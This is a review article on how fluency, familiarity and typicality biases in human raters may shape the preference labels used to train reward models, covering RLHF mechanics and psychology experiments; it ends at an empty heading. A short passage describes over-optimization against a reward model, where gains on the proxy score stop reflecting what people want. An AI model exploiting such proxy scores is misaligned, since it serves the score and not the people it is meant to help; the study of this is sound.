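# Processing fluency and familiarity effects in the human preference labels used to train reward models

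## How choices between two answers become a reward model

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model further. The reward model learns to score answers from people's choices. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. This choice is recorded as a preference label, and the reward model is trained on many thousands of these labels. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it did much to turn programs that merely continued a text into assistants such as ChatGPT.

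Suppose a rater compares two answers to the prompt "Why do we have leap years?" The first reads: "A year is slightly longer than 365 days, so we add an extra day every four years to keep the calendar in line with the seasons." The second reads: "The Earth needs 365 days and a quarter to get round the Sun. The calendar has nowhere to put a quarter of a day, so the quarters go in a jar, and every fourth February we empty it before the seasons slip." Both are correct, and both leave out that most century years are not leap years. The rater may pick the first because they find it the better explanation, or because they have read nearly the same sentence many times before and find it easy to read, but the label is the same either way.

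Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in and understands something, and people tend to think better of what they process easily. They also tend to like things more if they have encountered them before (the mere-exposure effect), prefer typical members of a category to unusual ones (prototypicality preference), and judge repeated statements truer than new ones (the illusory truth effect). If these tendencies affect raters, their preference labels reflect how familiar a text is as well as how good it is.

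### Collecting the choices

Developers start with a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. They first train it on example answers, so that it replies to a question instead of adding more questions. Then they draw several answers from it to the same prompt. The answers differ because the model chooses each next word partly at random. Raters then usually see a pair of these answers and mark the one they prefer, and the developers fit a reward model to these choices (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*).

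The historical template is InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI published shortly before ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and gathered rankings for some 33,000 training prompts. To save time, they had each rater rank between four and nine answers at once, then split each ranking into pairs, which gives six pairs from four answers and 36 from nine. Two raters agreed about 73% of the time, so a different rater would have produced a different label for roughly one comparison in four. In comparisons that close, even a slight preference for the more familiar answer could decide the label.

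The label records which answer the rater preferred, but not why. Some projects also ask how strongly the rater prefers it, on a scale of up to eight points, but Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that developers still commonly reduce this to "A" or "B" before fitting the reward model. Both answers may be wrong, and the rater may have preferred one only because it was clearer or less wrong than the other.

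Since InstructGPT, developers have often used a model judge, a language model that compares answers in place of a human rater. According to Lambert, whose book covers developments up to September 2026, academic studies find labels from models about as useful as human ones, but the leading laboratories still treat human labels as a competitive advantage, and the mix of human and model labels behind the latest models is not public. Preference training has also become one stage among several. For mathematics, developers can often check an answer automatically and reward the model for being correct. Preference labels are used mainly for style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, where a rater has the least to judge by other than how the text reads.

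### Fitting the score

A pile of choices is not yet a score. The bridge between them is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a rater chooses one of them. With r(A) and r(B) for the scores,

P(A chosen) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the stock leap-year answer scores 1.2 and the jar answer 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) is about 0.69, so the formula predicts that 69 raters in 100 pick the stock answer. Equal scores give exactly 50%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same prediction. The difference is also the logarithm of the odds, which here are e^0.8, or about 2.2 to 1.

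Developers usually build the reward model from a language model. They replace its last layer, which outputs probabilities for the next word, with one that outputs a single number. Then they train the model to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The training loss for each pair is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the rater picks the stock answer and 1.17 if the rater picks the jar, and training on the second choice moves the two scores closer together. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models this way. The models predicted the choices of the raters who supplied their training data 72% of the time and those of other raters 70% of the time, which is close to the rate at which the raters agreed with each other.

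The same arithmetic shows what happens to a shared taste. Imagine many pairs of equal merit. Raters who chose at random would split 50–50, and the best-fitting score difference would be zero. If they pick the more familiar answer 60% of the time, the best-fitting difference is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, in favour of familiarity. Collecting more labels does not remove this. It only pins down the 0.4 more exactly. And since a reward model exists to score answers that no rater has seen, it can extend the same credit to any new text in which it detects the familiar pattern. (Reward models do show something of the sort, whatever its origin: Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, found that ten openly available ones overvalued frequent words and word fragments.)

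### Training against the score

In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Left to itself this goes wrong, because the score only approximates what people want. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model, usually the version that has learned from example answers but not yet from preferences. For a single answer the training signal is

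score − β × (log p_trained − log p_start),

where the two p's are the probabilities that the model in training and the starting model give to that answer, and β sets how much straying costs. Say an answer scores 2.0, its log-probability has risen from −40 under the starting model to −30 under the trained one, and β is 0.1. The penalty is 0.1 × 10 = 1.0, and half the reward is gone. Averaged over the trained model's answers, the part in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Lambert reports that most RLHF systems still use this penalty in 2026.

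Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons to limit how far training moves the language model from its starting point. The limit keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it guards against mode collapse, in which a trained model's answers narrow to a few common ones. Lambert recounts an experiment at Anthropic that illustrates the first reason. Researchers split a preference dataset in half, fitted a separate reward model to each half, and trained a language model against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. This check catches the quirks of one reward model, but it would miss a preference the raters share, because that preference would be present in both halves of the data.

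Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model without a separate reward model. DPO treats β × (log p_trained − log p_start) as the answer's score, puts that score into the Bradley–Terry formula, and adjusts the language model until the formula fits the raters' choices. It uses the same labels, so a bias in them also affects the language model.

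### Log-likelihood as a measure of familiarity

To test whether raters favour familiar text, researchers need a measure of familiarity. They usually use log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a language model gives the text. Values nearer zero mean more predictable text. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a probability given everything before it. For example, if each word is one token and the model continues "Better late" with "than" at a probability of 0.9 and then "never" at 0.9, the natural logarithm of each probability is −0.11, so "than never" averages −0.11 per token. If the continuation is "than sorry" and "sorry" has a probability of 0.01, its logarithm is −4.61 and the average falls to −2.36.

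The log-probability is averaged over tokens because each further token makes the total more negative, which would penalise longer texts. But an average can mislead when a text is very short. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, measured the surprise of very short stories, which is the same average with the sign reversed. One model had answered a prompt with the single word "Silence", which scored 6.2 nats per token (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm) and so looked extremely original. Most of that score arose because the scoring model had no context for the text. They fixed this by placing the writing prompt before every story and averaging over the story's tokens alone. Scored that way, ordinary stories from the same family's base model averaged about 1.9.

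Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that a base model's probabilities reflect how typical a text is of human writing, because the model has learned to predict an enormous body of it. Typicality measured this way serves as a proxy for familiarity. A base model suits this purpose better than a finished assistant, whose probabilities already reflect preference training.

Log-likelihood under a language model is only a stand-in for how familiar a text is to a rater and how easily they can read it. No rater has read the whole training corpus, so a phrase that is routine in medical journals may be new to them. Predictable text can also be hard to read, as contract boilerplate is for most people, even though a model trained on thousands of contracts predicts it easily. Log-likelihood probably tracks exposure to common phrasing better than ease of reading.

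### When a preference for easy text is a bias

Zhang and colleagues write their suspicion about raters as an equation:

reward = true utility + α × log-likelihood + a noise term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term cancels when two answers are compared, because both share the same prompt. If α is above zero, the more typical of two equally good answers gets the higher score, which is called typicality bias; if α is zero, typicality has no effect of its own on the score. For illustration, if α is 0.4 and the stock leap-year answer is one nat per token more predictable than an equally good jar answer, the scores differ by 0.4 and about 60% of raters choose the stock answer.

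Whether a preference for easy text is a bias depends on what counts as true utility. Clear writing is a merit. Ouyang and colleagues put clear language first in the examples of helpfulness they gave raters for their final evaluations, and a sample five-point scale in Lambert's book requires clarity for its top two grades. A rater who prefers the stock answer because a ten-year-old would follow it at once is doing the job properly. The preference is a bias only when the ease does not itself make the answer better for the person who asked, so a measure of the bias should capture the preference that remains when merit is held fixed.

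What makes an answer good also depends on the request. Zhang and colleagues illustrate their argument with jokes about coffee, including one where the coffee goes to the police because it "got mugged" and one where cold brew is coffee that took a gap year. A familiar sentence is fine for someone who wants to understand leap years, but a joke is worse if the reader already knows it. Rewarding unusual text for its own sake would be no better, though. Nik Khah and Bahreini point out that human writing is not the most predictable text a model could produce, but that text a model generates by choosing improbable words is often broken.

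Merit is hard to hold fixed. Zhang and colleagues used a dataset whose raters had scored correctness separately from overall helpfulness, and compared answers with equal correctness scores. This rules out cases where the typical answer won because it was more correct, but equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, so the typical answer may have won because it was easier to follow. An α estimated from such pairs therefore mixes bias with some justified preference, and the correctness scores alone cannot separate the two.

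Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used human readers to test whether model judges' preference for markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) is a bias or a response to text that is easier to read. Two people compared 30 pairs with the same content in both formats and chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five model judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Soumik concludes that the judges are biased, because human readers do not share their strong preference. The sample is small, but the reasoning is sound for model judges. It cannot show whether human raters are biased, because their own preferences are in question and so cannot be the standard. Evidence about human raters would have to come from something other than preference, such as whether people who read the stock answer can explain leap years a day later any better than people who read about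 the jar.

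## Why easy processing makes things seem better and truer

People tend to like things more and believe them more readily when they are easy to process, even when the ease comes from something irrelevant, such as darker ink. Someone who finds the stock leap-year answer easy to follow may therefore think it better and truer, though they have learned only that it is easy to follow. Schwarz et al. (2020), in a review of consumer research, treat the feeling of ease as information that people use alongside the content of a message, and sometimes against it.

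### Kinds of ease

Perceptual fluency is how easily people can make out what is on the page or screen, which depends on things like contrast and typeface. Conceptual fluency is how easily they can work out what it means. A contract clause in large, clear type is easy to see but hard to understand. Two answers on a rater's screen normally share a typeface, so they differ mostly in conceptual fluency, whereas many of the classic experiments varied perceptual fluency. *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* (Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman, 2004), which applied the theory to beauty, deals mainly with perceptual fluency but argues that the same principles cover both.

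Processing can also be easy in an absolute sense, if it is fast and accurate, or in a relative sense, if it goes better than the person expected. Reber and colleagues give the example of a dentist's face, which patients recognise without effort anywhere. At the surgery they expect to see it and feel nothing in particular, but at an airport it strikes them as familiar.

People don't always notice when processing is easy. *Fluency, prediction and motivation* (Yoo, Jasko and Winkielman, 2024) separates felt fluency, which a person experiences as ease, from unfelt fluency, which is just as fast but isn't experienced that way. It cites a proposal that people start to feel ease when it surprises them, which would explain why they mostly notice relative ease.

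People are also poor at telling where the ease comes from. Reber and colleagues describe an experiment that varied the contrast of words and the readability of their font. Higher contrast helped people detect that a word had appeared but not identify it, while a more readable font helped them identify the word but not detect it. Both made the word seem easier to see. *Processing Fluency as the Source of Experiences* (2002) argues that speed at different stages of perception merges into a single experience of ease. If so, a reader who finds a text easy may have no direct way of knowing whether the cause is the print, the wording or having seen the same sentence before.

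### Ease as a small pleasure

In 2003 Winkielman, Schwarz, Fazendeiro and Reber proposed that easy processing is itself mildly pleasant, an idea they called hedonic marking. They reasoned that ease usually means things are going well: the mind is making progress with little effort, and whatever it is processing is probably familiar and so unlikely to be dangerous. The 2004 paper applied this idea to beauty, proposing that, other things being equal, the more fluently people process an object, the more pleasure they take in it.

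Much of the evidence comes from simple pictures. In one experiment, people saw pictures of everyday objects such as a desk or a bird, each preceded by a degraded outline flashed too briefly to notice. When the outline matched the picture, people recognised the picture sooner and liked it more. In another experiment, people looked at circles that stood out strongly or weakly from the background. They judged the high-contrast circles prettier when asked about prettiness and less ugly when asked about ugliness, so ease did not simply raise whatever rating the researchers asked for. Contrast made no difference when people had ten seconds to look and could see every circle easily, which is hard to explain if people just like contrast.

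Winkielman and Cacioppo tested whether easy processing produces pleasure by recording activity in facial muscles. Pictures that were easier to process produced more activity in the muscle people use to smile, within three seconds and before participants gave any rating. The muscle people use to frown showed no such difference.

Two experiments used words to vary conceptual fluency. Winkielman and Fazendeiro showed people a word and then a picture. People liked a picture most after its own name ("dog", then a dog), less after a related word ("key", then a lock) and least after an unrelated one ("snow", then a desk). *Sounds easy, looks nice* (Knight, Flavell and Mattys, 2025) describes an experiment by Whittlesea, in which people found words more pleasant when they followed from the written sentence they appeared in than when the sentence was neutral. Whittlesea's is perhaps the laboratory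 result most relevant to preference labels, because log-likelihood also measures predictability in context. However, his participants judged single words, not the quality of an answer.

Winkielman and Fazendeiro also tested whether people respond to the ease itself or to the pleasure it brings. They repeated the word-and-picture experiment with background music, and told some people that the music might affect how easily things came to mind. These people still preferred pictures that followed related words. They told others that the music might affect their feelings about the pictures, and the preference disappeared in this second group. People seem to base their liking on the pleasure, and to discount it if they think something else caused it.

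This kind of pleasure might also make people like something that didn't cause it. Knight and colleagues had people listen for a change of pitch in a noisy recording while an unrelated shape appeared on the screen. People liked the shape more when the tone was easier to hear. The effect persisted when there was a delay between the sound and the shape, but it was less reliable when the shape stayed still.

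### Ease as a sign of something else

People can also mistake the ease of processing something for evidence about it, which psychologists call misattribution. Whittlesea and colleagues showed people a rapid list of words and then a test word behind visual noise. When the test word was clearer, people were more likely to think, wrongly, that it had been in the list. The mistake disappeared once they knew the researchers were varying the clarity.

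Hedonic marking increases liking, but misattribution can shift judgments in several directions, depending on what the person takes the ease of processing to mean.

The best-known example is the illusory truth effect, in which people rate repeated statements as more likely to be true. *The Keats heuristic* (McGlone and Tofighbakhsh, 1999) describes a 1977 experiment in which Hasher and colleagues found this effect with unsubstantiated trivia statements, such as the claim that only technically advanced societies have divorce. The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process and people take the ease as a sign of truth. Yoo and colleagues cite work that found a similar effect without repetition, in which people judged simple statements truer when the print had higher contrast. Relying on familiarity has some basis, since a claim that many people repeat may well be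 right, but it makes popular mistakes seem just as true.

McGlone and Tofighbakhsh tested whether the form of a sentence could have a similar effect without repetition. They chose 30 rhyming aphorisms that nobody in a pilot group recognised, such as "Woes unite foes", and replaced a word in each with a synonym to break the rhyme, as in "Woes unite enemies" or "Misfortunes unite foes". Sixty students each read ten aphorisms with the rhyme and twenty without, and rated how accurately they described human behaviour on a nine-point scale. The rhyming versions averaged 6.38, and the two sets of altered versions averaged 5.15 and 5.33. When the researchers asked afterwards whether rhyming aphorisms are more accurate, all 60 students said no.

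It is less clear that ease explains why rhyming sayings seem truer. The students rated the rhyming and altered versions as equally comprehensible, which counts against a fluency explanation if comprehensibility is a fair measure of ease. In 1999 McGlone and Tofighbakhsh suggested instead that people treat beauty as a sign of truth. Their follow-up, *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), attributes the effect to readers mistaking ease for conviction, and reports a smaller effect among people cautioned to separate poetic form from meaning. Rhyme may make a sentence easier to process as sound without making it easier to understand, in which case both explanations could be partly right. Some of the altered versions were also clumsy ("Great spenders are bad loaners"), so part of the gap may come from the editing rather than the missing rhyme.

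### Needlessly complex prose

Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, tested longer passages. Most of the Stanford students he polled admitted to using complicated words to sound clever, and he ran five experiments to see whether this works. Each reader saw one version of a passage. In the admission-essay experiment, readers decided whether to accept the applicant and said how sure they were, and the two answers were combined into a score from −7 to 7. For the other ratings below, readers scored the intelligence of the passage's author from 1 to 7.

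| What Oppenheimer varied | Readers | Easier version | Harder version | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission essays: original words, or the longest synonyms in a thesaurus | 70 | 0.67 | −2.1 | 0.09 |
| Two translations of Descartes, with the author named | 39 in all | 6.5 | 5.6 | 0.06 |
| The same translations, with the author unnamed | | 4.7 | 4.0 | |
| Dissertation abstract: shorter synonyms, or original words | 85 | 4.80 | 4.26 | 0.05 |
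| Essay in a plain typeface, or a hard-to-read one | 51 | 4.50 | 4.04 | 0.10 |
| Essay in normal print, or from a printer low on toner | 27 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 0.01 |

One objection to the essay experiment is that replacing every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym produces bad prose, so readers were right to rate it lower. Oppenheimer answered this with a dissertation abstract, in which he replaced words just as mechanically but with simpler ones, and readers thought better of the author. Swapping words therefore does not always lower ratings, but the simpler abstract may really have been better writing, so the result is not evidence that readers were biased.

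The typeface experiment addresses the objection more directly because both versions used the same words. Oppenheimer matched the typeface of the instructions and rating scales to the essay's so that readers would not blame the applicant for the typeface. They still rated the applicant as less intelligent when the essay was hard to read.

The statistics are weaker than the paper suggests. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the change had no effect, and researchers conventionally want it below 0.05. Oppenheimer reports all five results as significant, but the p-values in the table, calculated from his own test statistics, are 0.05 or higher for the four results that favour easier text. (For the typeface he used a one-sided test, which halves the p-value.) Four results in the same direction are still better evidence than any one of them. It is also uncertain whether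 reading difficulty caused the results in the wording experiments, because his check for this gave a clear result with the admission essays but not with the translations or the abstract.

Low toner reversed the effect. Readers could see why the page was hard to read, and they rated the writer of the streaky essay as more intelligent than the writer of the clean one. Oppenheimer's explanation is that they tried to discount the difficulty and overcorrected. If hard reading had only annoyed people, streaky print should have lowered the ratings too. The result fits the misattribution account well, but it comes from a sample of 27 students.

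Readers may also use ease when they have better evidence. In *Make It Short and Easy* (2017), Silva, Chrobot and colleagues showed 58 people profiles of eBay sellers with usernames ranging from SIBU to VLEGTIQCLAPL. Sellers with easy names averaged 5.18 on a ten-point scale of trustworthiness, and those with difficult names averaged 3.97. Each profile also carried a star rating for reputation, which made a larger difference. Sellers with good reputations averaged 5.44 and those with bad ones 3.69. The names mattered at both levels of reputation, though the researchers had asked people to pay attention to the usernames, which may have enlarged the effect. In another experiment, how easy the product descriptions were to read also affected trust.

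In the same experiment, everyone rated every profile twice. Silva and colleagues expected trust to rise the second time because the profiles were now familiar, but it did not rise reliably. Either a single repetition did little to make the profiles easier to process, or people did not treat the added ease as a reason for trust.

### Where the simple theory fails

People often like things that are unfamiliar or hard to work out. Graf and Landwehr's *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest* (2017) cites some research linking aesthetic preference to easy processing and other research linking it to difficulty. Yoo and colleagues, including Winkielman, who helped write the 2004 theory, propose four revisions to it to try to account for both findings.

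Some explanations of fluency begin with the person's expectations. An androgynous face is a good example of a human face but a poor example of a man's or a woman's. People processed androgynous faces easily and liked them when they only had to detect faces, but found them difficult to process and disliked them when they had to sort faces into male and female. Yoo and colleagues connect this to predictive processing, a family of theories in which the mind constantly predicts what it will perceive and corrects itself when it is wrong. In one such theory, by Brielmann and Dayan, a thing is more fluent the more probable it is under the person's own model of the world.

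That is very close to log-likelihood, but it uses a reader's expectations instead of a language model's. This similarity gives some theoretical support for using typicality as a stand-in for ease. Another reason typicality and ease can differ is that a reader's expectations change with the task they are doing.

Ease also matters more when it is surprising. Made-up words such as "hension" and "phraug" seem familiar and pleasant, presumably because people read them faster than they expect to read nonsense. Other studies have found that relative ease also affects judgements of truth and preference. The 2004 paper nevertheless suggested that people go on enjoying symmetrical patterns and clear drawings after they have come to expect the ease, though Yoo and colleagues note that nobody had tested this. If only surprising ease counts, people who read a lot of smooth prose should gradually stop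 giving it credit for being easy to read.

Some people want to reach a firm conclusion and should value ease, while others want to explore and may prefer difficulty. Hansen and Topolinski found that people preferred atypical patterns to typical ones only after the researchers had put them in an exploratory frame of mind. Yoo and colleagues predict that people will like ambiguous art if their goal is just to think about it and dislike it if they have to decide what it means, but they describe this as untested.

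The remaining revision concerns conclusions that people want to reach. Many viewers admire Picasso's *Guernica* although its parts are hard to make out, and Yoo and colleagues attribute this partly to its anti-war message, which those viewers already favour. Ease can even make people like something less when its content is unwelcome. Yoo and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated patterns from a negative category lower when the patterns were easier to recognise, perhaps because ease brought the bad associations to mind more readily.

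These revisions make the theory more realistic but harder to refute. If a reader's goals can reverse the effect, almost any preference will fit the theory unless researchers establish the goal before they collect the ratings. Hansen and Topolinski did this, but the *Guernica* example lacks this step.

### Two texts side by side

Suppose someone wants a quick explanation of leap years and reads the stock answer next to the one about the jar. The theory predicts that they will lean towards the stock answer, because it is a little more pleasant to read and they may also take its ease as a sign that it is correct. They have less reason to discount that ease than Oppenheimer's readers, who knew about the low toner, because the wording is part of the answer they are judging. In 2004 Schwarz conjectured, without a test at the time, that people rely on ease when it comes from a feature of the thing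 itself and disregard it when the source is irrelevant.

Relative ease should also matter more when people read the answers together, since they can judge each against the other. The jar answer may seem more laboured beside the stock one than it would alone. This is an inference, because each of Oppenheimer's readers saw only one version.

The jar answer could still benefit from being easy to process. Reber and colleagues argue that the pleasure of easy processing is especially strong when people expected difficulty. A reader who expects the jar to be a muddled metaphor may be pleased to find that it works. A reader who wants to be amused may prefer the jar answer for its novelty.

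The theory does not predict the size of these effects, but they probably persist even when one answer is better than the other. In the eBay experiment, people gave more weight to a seller's reputation than to the name, but they still trusted sellers with easy names more.

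## Repeated exposure and the preference for typical examples

A single repetition did not reliably raise trust in the eBay experiment. In studies of the mere-exposure effect, participants encounter things many more times and are usually asked how much they like them or how good they are. In studies of prototypicality preference, people favour typical members of a category even when they have never seen them before. Both effects could lead a rater to favour the stock leap-year answer, because the rater has seen its phrases before and it is a typical explanation of leap years.

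### Common words and good words

The modern research began with Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, and much of his evidence came from language. He asked 100 students which word in each of 154 pairs of opposites had the more favourable meaning. The preferred word was the rarer one in only 28 pairs, based on a large count of words in printed English. He also found a correlation of 0.83 between the logarithm of a word's frequency and its rating in a list of 555 adjectives, which people had rated by how much they would like a person described that way.

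This does not show that frequent use makes a word seem good, since people may talk more about good things. Zajonc also considered that English may have more negative words than positive ones, so each negative word is used less. Students who sorted adjectives put roughly 2.3 times as many in the "bad" pile as in the "good" one. The preferred words in his pairs were on average 2.3 times as common as their opposites, so people may use positive and negative words about equally often overall.

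People's liking for the look of a letter correlated 0.84 with how often English uses it. This correlation is harder to explain by saying that people use what they like more often, because a letter's frequency does not depend on how much people like its shape. Zajonc also describes an experiment in which Frincke and Johnson asked people which word in each of 108 pairs of homophones was more pleasant. People chose the more common word in 1,836 of 3,132 choices (59%), which is a score difference of about 0.35 in the Bradley–Terry model. This result is among the closest in form to a preference label, but the words in each pair differed in meaning, and the more common ones may have had more pleasant meanings.

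### Repetition in the laboratory

Zajonc tested whether exposure itself changes people's judgements by having 72 people see and pronounce made-up "Turkish" words, some once and others up to 25 times. Some people saw a given word often and others saw it rarely, so the sound of a particular word could not explain the result. He then told the participants that the words were adjectives and asked them to guess how good each meaning was, from 0 to 6. Words they had never seen averaged 2.56, and words they had seen 25 times averaged 3.61. All 12 words received higher ratings with more exposure.

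Practice at pronouncing the words might have caused this effect, so in a second experiment people only looked at characters resembling Chinese ones. They rated all but one of the characters more favorably after more exposure. In a third experiment, people saw yearbook photographs of men and said how much they might like each man. More exposure raised the ratings for nine of the 12 photographs.

Ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so the first few exposures made the most difference. Zajonc used this relationship to explain why Amster and Glasman had found no effect when people repeated ordinary English words. Going from one exposure to ten raises the natural logarithm by 2.3, but ten more exposures to a word someone has already met 1,000 times raise it by only 0.01.

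By the same reasoning, reading "in line with the seasons" once more should not change how much a rater likes the phrase. Raters could still like a phrase they have met hundreds of times considerably more than one they have never met, if the logarithmic pattern continues that far beyond the 25 exposures where Zajonc's experiments stopped. The pattern resembles the equation of Zhang and colleagues, in which the reward rises with the logarithm of a text's probability. This gives some support to the form of their equation but does not establish the size of α for whole answers.

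### When repetition stops working

In *Mere exposure effect*, Bornstein and Craver-Lemley count more than 400 published studies of the effect. Bornstein pooled the first 20 years of this research in a 1989 meta-analysis. According to the summary by Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner in *Liking and Memory for Musical Stimuli as a Function of Exposure*, the effect was stronger for complex items than for simple ones, for brief exposures, and when some time passed before the rating. Liking often stopped rising after about ten exposures.

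Bornstein also found a stronger effect when people did not remember the items. In a 1980 experiment by Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc, people saw several polygons five times each, for one millisecond at a time. When later shown an old polygon and a new one, they preferred the old one 60% of the time but recognised it only 48% of the time, no better than guessing. One explanation is that people who remember an item attribute its ease of processing to having seen it before rather than to liking it. If so, the effect should be weaker when a rater recognises a stock phrase. But Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, cite more recent work suggesting that the effect is smaller or absent when people are unaware of the exposure, so the role of awareness is unsettled.

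In a 2017 meta-analysis of 268 curves from 81 articles, Montoya and colleagues found that liking rose with exposure and then fell. Mrkva and Van Boven put the peak at about 60 exposures for experiments like their own. The curve had this shape for things people saw but not for things they heard, and for exposures shorter than ten seconds or longer than a minute. It appeared whether people saw one item repeatedly or a mixture of items. It also appeared when people gave their ratings after seeing everything, but this condition does not match raters' work well, because raters usually judge each set of answers before moving on to the next.

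The effect of exposure may also depend on the question people answer. In experiments from the early 1970s, Saegert and Jellison, and later Cottrell and colleagues, found that ratings of goodness kept rising with exposure, while ratings of preference rose and then fell. Familiarity might therefore affect labels differently when raters are asked to choose the "better" answer than when they are asked to choose the one they prefer.

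People also get bored sooner when they pay close attention. Szpunar and colleagues played 40 students 15-second excerpts of orchestral music, some twice, some eight times and some 32 times. Half the students had to name the lead instrument each time. These students liked the music more after two plays and seemed to like it more again after eight, but after 32 plays they liked it no more than music they had never heard. The other students heard the music quietly in one ear while following a story in the other, and their liking was still rising at 32 plays.

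Raters are more like the students who had to name the instrument, because they must read closely to compare answers. They seldom see the same answer many times, but they may see the same phrases. If InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors had shared its 33,000 training prompts equally, each would have handled about 800 prompts and read more than 3,000 answers. If one answer in ten had opened with the same phrase, each contractor would have read it over 300 times. The phrase might have seemed pleasantly familiar in the first week but tiresome by the last. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments repeated whole items, often within an hour, rather than phrases over weeks of work.

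Researchers have also failed to find the effect where they expected it. *Study challenges idea that we prefer faces we've seen more often* (Young, 2022) reports four experiments by Jason Chow and colleagues at Vanderbilt University, each with 50 younger and 50 older adults. Participants saw some faces more often than others and identified each person's gender. Five to ten minutes later, they rated how much they would like each person. Repetition made no difference in either age group, and the researchers describe this as substantial evidence against an effect, which is a stronger claim than finding no evidence for one. Both groups preferred younger faces, which shows that the method could detect differences in liking.

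Chow and colleagues suggest that people may hesitate to say they like or dislike someone on the basis of a face. Raters would not have this reason to hesitate, since their job is to judge text. Chow and colleagues also suggest that the effect may shrink as researchers test it on broader groups of people, which would be a reason for caution about text as well.

### Exposure compared with what?

In most of these experiments, people saw the frequent items among others that appeared less often. Mrkva and Van Boven argue that the frequent items gain mainly because they stand out from the rest, which they call salience. They compared earlier experiments in which people had seen certain Chinese characters nine times. On a scale from −3 to 3, those characters averaged 0.77 when others had appeared three times, 0.20 when others had appeared 81 times, and −0.02 when others had appeared 243 times. Because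 these experiments may have differed in other ways, Mrkva and Van Boven tested the idea directly.

One experiment had 400 participants, recruited online. One group saw some items nine times, some three times and some once, and rated the most frequent items 0.52 points higher than the least frequent. In three other groups, each person saw all their items equally often. The group that saw them nine times gave ratings only 0.22 points higher than the group that saw them once. The absolute number of exposures still mattered, but less than how often an item appeared relative to the others.

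In another experiment, with 192 people, the items shown nine times were either the most or the least frequent in the slideshow. People liked items more when they were relatively frequent, and after controlling for this, the researchers detected no effect of the absolute number of exposures. The gain also depended on meaning. For words people took to be positive, the average rating rose from 0.67 at the lowest relative exposure to 0.96 at the highest, but for negative words it hardly changed. Familiar wording may therefore barely improve a rater's opinion of an answer they already dislike.

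It is less certain that salience explains the effect. In these experiments, people's ratings of how much an item stood out accounted for more of the effect than their ratings of how easy it was to process. But Mrkva and Van Boven acknowledge that people also judge ease by comparison, so the results do not rule out fluency. In one of the five experiments, repeated exposure did not significantly raise liking.

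If fluency matters most, the more familiar of two answers should have an advantage in a direct comparison. If salience matters most, the jar answer could benefit when it appears among several stock explanations, because, as Mrkva and Van Boven note, a single novel item attracts attention when everything around it is familiar. They tested words, characters and abstract art, not passages of text, so we can't tell from their results which of these would happen with model answers.

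### Typical faces, patterns and objects

People tend to find a composite of many photographed faces more attractive than ordinary individual faces. A common explanation is that average features once signalled a healthy mate. However, de Vries and colleagues (2010) note that people also prefer typical watches, cars and abstract patterns, a preference that mate choice cannot explain. Averageness also doesn't fully explain which faces people prefer, because they find an exaggerated composite of attractive faces more attractive than a plain composite.

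In *Prototypes are attractive because they are easy on the mind*, Winkielman, Halberstadt and colleagues (2006) tested whether people prefer typical examples because they are easier to process. People sorted patterns into categories and rated how attractive they were. One experiment used random dots and another used common geometric shapes, and the patterns in both varied in how typical they were. People categorised the more typical patterns faster and found them more attractive. Controlling for speed reduced this preference but did not eliminate it. The typical dot patterns also produced slight activity in the muscles people use to smile, as easier pictures did in Winkielman and Cacioppo's experiment.

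This is good evidence that fluency contributes, but it isn't conclusive because the two experiments measured how fast people categorised the patterns and did not vary that speed independently of typicality. Vogel et al. (2020) describe another possibility, that people are surest what a typical example is because it most resembles the rest of its category, and they dislike being unsure. If so, a rater might mark down the jar answer because they can't tell whether it is an explanation or a joke, even if every sentence is easy to read.

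Whether something is typical depends on the category people have in mind, which is why liking for androgynous faces depended on the sorting task. Similarly, the jar answer would be an odd encyclopedia entry but is a fairly normal way to explain leap years to a child. The prompt may not make clear which the person wants, and raters may reasonably assume different things. Log-likelihood is conditioned on the prompt, but not on how a particular rater understood it.

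In *The deviation-from-familiarity effect*, Diel and Lewis (2022) tested whether knowing a category well strengthens the preference for typical members. They used greebles, computer-generated figures that each have a body and four attached parts. They trained one group of students to recognise individual greebles for about an hour a day over five days, while another group had never seen any. Both groups then rated normal greebles, blends of several greebles, and distorted greebles with parts in the wrong places. Neither group found the blends more attractive than the normal ones, and only the trained students found the distorted ones more uncanny than the normal ones.

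Expertise therefore made people more sensitive to departures from the norm but did not make them like average examples more. A doctor who rates medical answers may also react more strongly than other people to an answer that breaks the usual pattern. But a greeble with its parts in the wrong places is more like a garbled answer than an inventive one, so the experiment gives little reason to expect experts to dislike originality.

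### When people enjoy difficulty

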